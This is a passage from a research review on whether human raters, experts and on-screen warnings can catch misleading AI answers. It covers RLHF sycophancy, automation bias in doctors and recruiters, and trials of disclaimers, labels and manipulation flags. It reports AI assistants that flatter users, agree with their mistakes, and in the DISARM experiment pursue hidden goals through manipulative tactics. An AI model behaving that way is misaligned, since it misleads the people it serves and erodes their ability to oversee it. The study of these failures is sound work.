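Whether RLHF encourages misleading answers depends partly on whether raters have consistent preferences that it can exploit, possibly including a preference for confidence. In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write answers in different tones. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the three researchers checked a sample of about 60 answers in each tone, in place of experts.

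| Tone of the answer | Answers in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Answers in which the researchers marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order to the researchers, finding the fewest errors where there were probably the most. They had been told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have done better. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers knew their own hypothesis and the samples were small. The cautious answers were shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. This helps explain why they had fewer errors, but not why the crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

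Ratings of assertiveness correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. Part of this correlation may be legitimate, since confidence is often justified in a good answer. But a reward model trained on such ratings gets no separate information about whether the confidence was justified.

### Answers that agree with the user

The other well-studied preference is for answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human preferences by 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic each answer was, and then tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful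 answers were also more likely to be chosen.

In a test using 266 common misconceptions, crowdworkers compared a correction that explained the mistake with a persuasive answer that agreed with it. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. Flattery cannot explain their errors, because the mistaken beliefs were not their own. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored the agreeing answer higher for 95% of the full set of misconceptions.

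A more recent analysis suggests that the preference for agreement is weaker and less general than this work implied. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often correct. They had a language model classify users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and grade how far each answer agreed. Its verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. For three large sets of human preferences, they calculated how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

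| Set of preferences | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, the set that Sharma and colleagues used | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters from five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and training on it would do little harm if the model learned to agree mainly in those cases. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters clearly favoured answers that endorsed mistaken moral claims. One of the reward models in the disputed reading experiment also came from Chatbot Arena votes.

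The difference may depend on who does the rating. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena users rate answers to their own prompts, which fits the conjecture. But the three sets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison cannot confirm it.

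### Raters who defend an answer they rejected

Some preferences are so weak that raters do not notice when someone reverses them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice on a separate page. In 200 cases, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

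This does not show that the original choices were bad. Some participants may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button, or thought it pointless to object. Nine people who had reported no swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so 91% overestimates how many swaps went unnoticed. Still, people who can argue readily for either answer probably had no strong reason for their choice, and a confident tone or a welcome conclusion could easily sway them.

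Developers may not see the resulting errors in their usual checks. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF at random, a reward model trained on them lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Random mistakes partly cancel out across many raters, but a preference that most raters share does not, and even a small shared preference can have a large effect.

### How selection magnifies a small preference

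Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers are slanted, and that raters approve 80% of slanted answers and 70% of sound ones. Raters may favor the slanted answers only because an answer that leaves out the drawbacks can seem clearer. In each round of a simplified training process, the developer keeps the approved answers and trains the assistant to produce slanted and sound answers in the same proportions as the ones kept.

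The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of slanted answers for each sound one. The odds start at 1 to 99. Each round keeps 0.8 of the slanted answers and 0.7 of the sound ones, so the odds multiply by 0.8/0.7, or 8/7. After *n* rounds:

odds = (1/99) × (8/7)ⁿ

| Rounds | Slanted answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 12.7% |
| 35 | 52% |

After 20 rounds, the odds of a slanted answer have grown about 14-fold and the share of slanted answers is about 13%, although the raters' preferences have not changed. This can happen even if most raters never notice a slant and none knowingly prefers one. If the approval rates were swapped, 20 rounds would cut the share to about 0.07%. Selection therefore magnifies raters' judgement, good or bad, by increasing the share of whichever kind of answer they approve more often.

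The ten-point gap is hypothetical, but Stray and colleagues found a small gap in the same direction between political answers that took the reader's side and balanced ones.

Shapira and colleagues show that the mathematics of real RLHF is similar, although it does not work in separate rounds. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by exp(β × reward), where β is how hard the training pushes toward high rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The odds of an undesirable kind of answer are therefore multiplied by the average of exp(β × reward) for that kind, divided by the average for all other answers. In the example, 20 rounds correspond to a ratio of about 14.

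Developers normally limit β by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point, which also limits the growth. Training also has little effect on undesirable kinds of answers that the model almost never gives.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user expressed a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement with the mistake more common on those questions and less common on the rest. This may be why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised answers against Claude 2's reward model, with some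 kinds of sycophancy increasing and others decreasing.

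## Whether expertise helps

If ordinary raters approve wrong or one-sided answers, an obvious remedy is to hire experts. These could be people who know the subject, people who know how AI works, people practiced at judging AI-written text, or professionals responsible for the decision. Most experiments on expertise concern errors rather than slant, so they provide more evidence about whether experts resist bad advice than about whether they notice one-sided answers.

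### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's diagnoses alongside ordinary medical references, and about 70% did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into GPT-4o's advice on three of the six cases.

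| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, the loss on the affected cases was twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

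Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. But the other doctors had correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap may come from that advice helping them. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

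### Whether more experience means fewer mistakes

All of the participants in Qazi and colleagues' trial were doctors, so it cannot show how much medical knowledge protected them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with simple automated suggestions, which they believed came from a new AI product, but without explanations from a language model. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

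| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong, but they were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. The three experience groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that checked only routine performance would not have seen the difference.

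*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors with the public. The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs, two of which the AI got wrong. When a language model explained the AI's verdict, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. They also asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph, and wrong AI verdicts changed the physicians' accuracy by about two points at most.

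This contrast probably exaggerates the physicians' resistance. Their task was much harder, and without AI they ranked the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Accuracy also would not change if a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis, even though the AI had changed the physician's answer.

Xu and colleagues also gave 320 medical students the same task for comparison. They classed participants as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong, and the deferential share was about seven percentage points higher among students. This measure mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong diagnoses but proposed other wrong ones would still count as deferential. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department,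 Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall, which overstates a difference of this size.

### When wrong advice comes with a citation

Correct initial answers, which doctors could then abandon, were more common in an experiment with dermatology physicians. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong answers from the assistant were its own mistakes.

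Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so the assistant was useful overall. In 48 cases, however, a physician had been right and the assistant was wrong, and physicians kept their right answer in only 31 of them. Whether they did so depended heavily on what they thought of the sources:

| Physician's view of the cited sources | Adopted the assistant's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Gave up their own right answer when the assistant was wrong |
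|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the assistant's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

When physicians thought a source supported the assistant, they followed its wrong advice almost as readily as its right advice. The assistant had retrieved these sources from a collection of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, so checking that they existed would not have exposed the error. But this is a subgroup analysis based on the physicians' own ratings. It doesn't show that the citations changed their minds, because physicians who were already persuaded by the answer may have read the source more generously.

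Comparable trials in other professions are scarce. In programming, the closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues, whose raters knew Python and could run tests but still approved about 30% of the wrong programs even before RLHF. In law, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) examined AI systems that give wrong verdicts with near-total confidence. It surveyed 380 Indian law students about their vulnerability to such systems but did not test practising lawyers. An older experiment that Requarth describes gives some reason to doubt that lawyers would resist such influence. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and the irrelevant number influenced their decision.

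### Knowing about AI

People who understand how language models work should know that a fluent answer can be wrong. It is less clear whether this knowledge helps them judge a particular answer. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had received 20 hours of teaching and still lost accuracy, but the study had no untrained group, so there is no way to tell whether they would have lost more without the teaching.

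Attempts to teach AI literacy have had mixed results. In one study, a short intervention did not make participants rely less on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). But *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Both findings could hold, because a student may learn to use an assistant more thoughtfully without getting better at rejecting its wrong answers.

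Some of the evidence suggests that AI literacy mainly affects confidence. Requarth describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Participants with higher AI literacy were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. Requarth takes this as evidence that knowledge of AI makes people worse at sensing its influence. That goes too far, because participants were judging their test performance, not whether ChatGPT had swayed them. The study also compared people who already differed in AI literacy and may have differed in other ways.

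There is a little evidence that knowing about AI increases resistance to persuasion. Fisher and colleagues found that biased political chatbots had somewhat less effect on people who knew more about AI, though this was also a comparison between existing groups. Digital Health Insights mentions a survey in which heavier users of AI were more likely to trust its output, but people who trust AI also have more reason to use it. None of these studies tested whether people who know more about AI are better at noticing slant.

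### Practice at recognising AI text

Practice helps much more clearly when the task is to tell AI-written text from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people to judge articles of up to 1,000 words. Four of them never used language models or used them only for purposes other than writing. On a first set of 60 articles, these four flagged 56.7% of the AI-written articles and about 52% of the human-written ones as AI-written, which gives a d′ of about 0.1. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average.

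The other five often used language models for writing and editing. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, which gives a d′ above 3. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles had been disguised to hide their origin.

However, the skill may not transfer well to new models. One of the five caught at least 87% of the AI articles from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those from o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study. That reader then caught none of the o1-Pro articles that the researchers had altered to seem more human. This failure did not show in the majority vote because the other four still did well.

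Five people are also too few to show that heavy use produces the skill. Russell and colleagues began with one daily user who did almost perfectly, then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found that those who used AI more often were no better at recognising its writing. The two results may be compatible, because Milička and colleagues asked about use of any kind, while Russell and colleagues' experts used AI to write and edit. The experts also judged whole articles, whereas the Czech participants saw passages of about 100 words.

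Feedback helped the Czech participants. Each of them read 17 pairs of passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right. That group averaged 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for the group without feedback. These scores are equivalent to d′ values of about 0.55 and 0.2. The averages include the early pairs, when the feedback group had little chance to learn.

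Participants tended to assume that a person had written the passage that was easier to read, but about 70% of the time they found the AI passage easier. Without feedback, they did worse than chance on the answers they were most confident about. The feedback corrected this misconception, and participants who received it were highly accurate when they were highly confident.

### Why recognising AI text does not reveal slant

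People who ask an assistant a question already know that a machine wrote the answer, so they learn nothing new by recognising AI writing. The clues to AI writing also don't show whether an answer is slanted. Russell and colleagues' experts looked for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. These could all appear in a balanced answer about heat pumps and be absent from a slanted one. Two answers from the same model will usually share a style even if one of them leaves out the running costs.

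Similar training might still work for slant. Milička and colleagues could give reliable feedback because they knew who had written each passage, and researchers who tell a model to slant half its answers would likewise know which ones were slanted. They could tell participants after each answer whether it was slanted, then test them on new topics and a different model to see whether the skill generalizes. Neither Milička and colleagues nor Russell and colleagues tried this, because they were studying authorship.

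People get little of this feedback in ordinary use. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted how much they relied on an AI adviser when they learned the correct answer after each question. But it also notes that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't know, and that the results of financial or dietary advice may take a long time to appear. When an answer is slanted, the result may never reveal the problem. Someone who follows the one-sided answer and buys a gas boiler gets a boiler that works, and doesn't find out what a heat pump would have cost to run.

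### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, on the assumption that the people overseeing them can correct their faults. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this assumption for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. The applicants had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

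About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from an AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both AIs were statistical models that scored applicants, not chatbots. The researchers told the professionals who saw grades which system had produced them, and warned those using the second system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

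The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Neither AI had much influence, since they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades were two steps apart. This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

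The researchers had told the professionals about the bias, so the problem was how they used that information, not whether they could detect the bias. Their incentives may partly explain this, because the discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately and the experiment paid for good performers, not fairness. Outside the experiment, recruiters also have to consider discrimination law and their company's reputation. All the participants were professionals, so the experiment does not show whether other people would have done worse.

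Gaudeul and colleagues also held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. Recruiters who see their role this way have more reason to catch an AI that recommends unsuitable people than one that is unfair to rejected applicants. The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. The Joint Research Centre's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

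### Why experts do better or worse

The most plausible advantage of subject experts is that they can compare the assistant's answer with their own. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while someone without training may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. The differences between experienced and inexperienced radiologists, and between physicians and students, fit this account. But researchers cannot assign experience at random, and these groups also differ in age and in how comfortable they are overruling a machine.

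Xu and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants saw the AI's verdict before or after giving their own. If independent judgement protects experts, seeing the verdict first should weaken that protection. Among physicians who received a language model's explanation, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's verdict came first. With about 19 physicians in each group, this difference is only three or four people, and the order made no clear difference to final accuracy across all the physicians. The result supports the idea that independent judgement protects experts, but a larger test is needed.

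This protection should also weaken as a question moves beyond what the expert knows. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that the benefit was much smaller when the suggestions were biased. So the physicians who gained most were probably the least able to check the AI's suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

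Time pressure could have the same effect by keeping experts from using what they know, but none of these experiments varied the time available, so this is a guess. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes per case on average, longer than many real consultations, and the errors still affected them.

According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies find that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. An expert who ignores all advice can seem to have good judgement because they resist every wrong answer, but they also get no benefit from the right ones. The recruiters and bankers came close to this pattern, because they discounted both systems equally. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did not, since they adopted right advice in 64% of the cases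 where they had been wrong and gave up a right answer in 35% of the cases where the assistant was wrong.

Experts should have a further advantage with slanted answers, because they know more about what a full answer would contain. The medical trials did not test this, because their wrong answers conflicted with a correct diagnosis, whereas a slanted answer may contain nothing false. Requarth argues that rejecting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's view of a problem has shifted. A neuroscientist who asks an assistant for comments on a grant proposal may reject every suggested change and still end up focusing on the weaknesses the assistant happened to raise.

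Experts may be particularly bad at recognising this kind of influence. In another experiment that Requarth describes, researchers showed houses with manipulated asking prices to undergraduates and to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, while most agents denied it and credited the features of the house, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

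## Trials of warnings, labels and live flags

Most people who ask an assistant a question are not experts on the subject, so they cannot fill in what a slanted answer leaves out. A developer or regulator could warn them on screen. Researchers have tested warnings ranging from a general reminder that AI can distort a text to highlighting of the exact words used to pressure the reader. A warning might help people notice slant, help them resist it, or only make them trust AI less, and few of the trials measured all three effects.

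### Standing disclaimers

Major AI products already display a reminder that the assistant can make mistakes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested a more pointed version on people who write with AI. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then edited an AI-written version of each until it reflected their view. They left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases. But readers who did not know which paragraphs involved AI thought the writers seemed more extreme and confident in the AI versions. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

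The researchers recruited another 669 writers and showed most of them a pop-up disclaimer, to test whether writers were unaware of the problem. Writers had to acknowledge the disclaimer before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One group read that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change. A second group read only about effects that writers generally like, such as clearer text, and a third read about both. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. None of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly.

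Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why writers accept distorted text. But the disclaimers described AI's general tendencies without showing how it had changed the paragraph on the screen. A writer who rereads a fluent version of their own opinion and sees nothing wrong may decide that this paragraph was unaffected. The result is also more about behaviour than noticing, because the researchers didn't record whether writers saw any exaggeration.

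Changing the text worked better than warning about it. In another experiment, the researchers generated several AI paragraphs and automatically chose the one most likely to preserve the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about 55%, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without this selection. Training a model on writers' approval would therefore tend to bring the exaggeration back.

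### Forewarnings

A forewarning tells people before they read that the assistant may be biased or may try to persuade them. Psychologists studied forewarnings before chatbots existed, along with inoculation, in which people first see a weakened form of a misleading argument together with a rebuttal. Smith and colleagues took the expected effect for their experiment on manipulation warnings from a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which put the average benefit of such methods at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations. That is roughly eight or nine points on the experiment's 100-point belief scale.

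Williams-Ceci and colleagues found no such benefit when they warned people about biased autocomplete. Warnings about chatbots have worked better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. In one, GPT-4.1 tried to change participants' minds about housing policy, and in the other, Grok 4.5 argued with them about one of 15 political questions. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48%.

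The general warning reduced the change by only 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the housing experiment and by 3.2 in the other, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. However, the models mostly argued against participants' initial views, so some of the measured change was probably high and low ratings drifting back toward the middle, which a warning can't prevent. The warning may therefore have removed more than half of the change that persuasion caused.

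In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning, a difference well within chance. With only about 400 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the more specific warning.

Participants' trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against persuasion. This is evidence against a general loss of trust in AI, but participants could still have discounted everything that one assistant argued, whether or not the argument was sound. Every assistant in these experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments do not show how the warning would have affected people's response to a fair answer.

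### Labels that name the author or the aim

Several governments now require labels that identify AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing.

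The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed that increase by about 0.1 points, and an effect of more than two points in either direction is unlikely. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. People had noticed the label, since 94.6% of those shown it believed it. However, the word "expert" may have made it more reassuring than an ordinary label.

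Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written. In another, people thought an AI source less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. Differences in what was measured may partly explain the conflict, because how persuasive readers think a message is can differ from how much it changes their views.

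Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared an "AI-generated" label with a statement of the chatbot's aim. They ran the experiment in the week before a European Union rule requiring chatbots to be identifiable as AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The 1,500 British participants all talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Attitudes moved 12.6 points toward the policy with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent label. They moved only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and that it would not admit to persuading them.

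The authorship label may have failed because knowing that a machine wrote an argument gives a reader little reason to doubt it. Readers have more reason for doubt when they know that the chatbot has instructions to change their minds, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Participants' prior knowledge explains the failure less well. At least 98% of them in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, but Gallegos and colleagues' label also had no effect, even though only 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the message.

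Stating the aim affected how much participants noticed the persuasion as well as how much they resisted it. They rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, and said they had looked harder for flaws and argued back more in their heads. The authorship label alone barely changed perceived manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they cannot say which of these made the difference. They also point out that such a disclosure depends on the chatbot's operator being honest, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

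A "Sponsored" label also reveals a motive, but in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment it did not clearly reduce how often people chose sponsored books, even with a warning beforehand.

### Prompts to verify

A developer can give readers a way to check an answer instead of telling them what to think of it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try out a supposed health assistant that gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant wrote in a conversational style to some participants and more impersonally to others. The researchers also varied the screen, which showed either no means of checking, an icon warning that the information might be wrong, an optional button for checking the evidence, or a button that participants had to click before continuing.

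The conversational style made people trust the false information more. The researchers attribute this to the friendly style, which seems to suppress a stereotype of machines as mechanical and incapable of judgement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that the icon was not enough to counteract this effect, and that only people who clicked a button became more sceptical. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. Some of them were probably suspicious already, so the results from people who were required to click are better evidence that checking itself changes minds.

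This remedy works better against false claims than slanted ones. A fact-check would have exposed the claim about ginger, but every sentence in the one-sided boiler answer would pass, and a reader who ran the check might trust that answer more. A tool for detecting slant would have to find missing evidence, which is much harder than confirming what is on the page.

### Flags on the persuasive words

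Smith and colleagues tested the most specific warnings, using an interface they call DISARM. All 488 participants asked for advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden goal, and 238 of them also saw the interface. After the assistant's third reply, a notice in the middle of the screen warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social) in the latest reply.

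From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users who clicked on the reply saw the relevant words highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it could serve. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation, laid out like a nutrition label. An earlier version always showed a detailed list of tactics beside the chat, but people in the preliminary interviews found it overwhelming and rarely used it.

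| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the assistant's goal (100-point scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| "Biased toward a particular conclusion" (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Trust that the assistant had good intentions (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Plan to act on at least some of the advice (1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The difference in belief change was 0.5 standard deviations, somewhat more than Banas and Rains's average. Some of the change in both groups was probably low ratings rising on their own, so the flags may have blocked almost all of the persuasion. But some participants who had read what the assistant was trying to make them believe may have kept their ratings down to avoid looking gullible.

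The bias ratings show that participants absorbed the information in the flags, but not that anyone became better at spotting slant unaided. Testing that would require another conversation without flags. Participants' confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points in both groups.

After the researchers revealed the hidden goal, trust in AI assistants in general had fallen in both groups. On one of the four questions, whether assistants have their users' best interests in mind, trust fell further among people who had seen flags (by 0.43 points out of 7, compared with 0.06 in the other group). The flags may therefore have caused some general distrust, although trust did not clearly fall further among these people on the other three questions.

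### What people did with the flags

Smith and colleagues also classified the 1,927 messages that participants in the flagged group sent. In 40.5% of them, participants continued the conversation without resisting. They disputed the advice itself in 28.4% and redirected the assistant in 24.0%, for example by asking for other options. They challenged the assistant's motives in only 4.6%. One participant who did so complained that "it feels like you are steering me to only that option".

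The 4.6% includes messages that people sent before the first notice appeared, roughly a third of the total. Even if every challenge came after the notice, challenges would make up only about 7% of those later messages. The researchers did not classify the other group's messages, so they cannot tell whether the flags made people challenge the assistant more often. A low rate of challenges doesn't mean that people ignored the flags, because someone can reply politely and disregard the advice.

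Participants who went along with the assistant in more of their messages moved further toward its goal (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging its motives was not reliably correlated with which way participants moved. These are only correlations, and people who were already hard to persuade may have resisted more. Still, users can resist an assistant without accusing it of manipulation.

### Where the flags came from

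DISARM's main limitation is that the manipulative model supplied the flags itself. Before writing each reply, it chose which tactic and hidden goal to use, if any, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues chose this design to study the effect of warnings without a detector's errors. A company that wants to conceal an assistant's aim will not disclose these choices, so an independent warning system would have to work from the text alone.

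The researchers tried to produce flags from the text with a classifier, but gave up. The classifier barely agreed with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), who agreed only moderately with each other, so it is unclear what a classifier should learn to reproduce. The experiment shows how much protection people might get from flags that reveal the model's real plan, but nobody yet knows how to produce such flags from the text.

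Flags from a weak detector could do more harm than good. If 50 of every 1,000 replies are manipulative, a detector that flags 60% of those and 20% of the sound replies would produce 30 correct flags and 190 false ones. Only about one flag in seven would be right. A user might reject good medical advice because the detector wrongly flagged it for emotional pressure. Smith and colleagues could not measure this harm because their experiment did not include an honest assistant.

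They also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary only together. The opening notice was itself a forewarning and may have produced some of the benefit on its own.

### Why some warnings work and others fail

| Type of warning | Noticing | Resistance | Trust in AI generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer (Röttger and colleagues) | No data | No clear change in editing or preference | No data |
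| General forewarning (Orchinik and Rand) | No data | Persuasion fell by about half | No clear change |
| "AI-generated" label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | No data |
| Statement of the chatbot's aim (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Higher ratings of manipulation | Persuasion fell by about half | No data |
| Button for checking the evidence (Liao and Sundar) | No data on slant | Less belief in false claims after clicking | No data |
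| Live flags (Smith and colleagues) | Higher ratings of bias | Persuasion fell by 78% | Fell with and without flags, further on one question with them |

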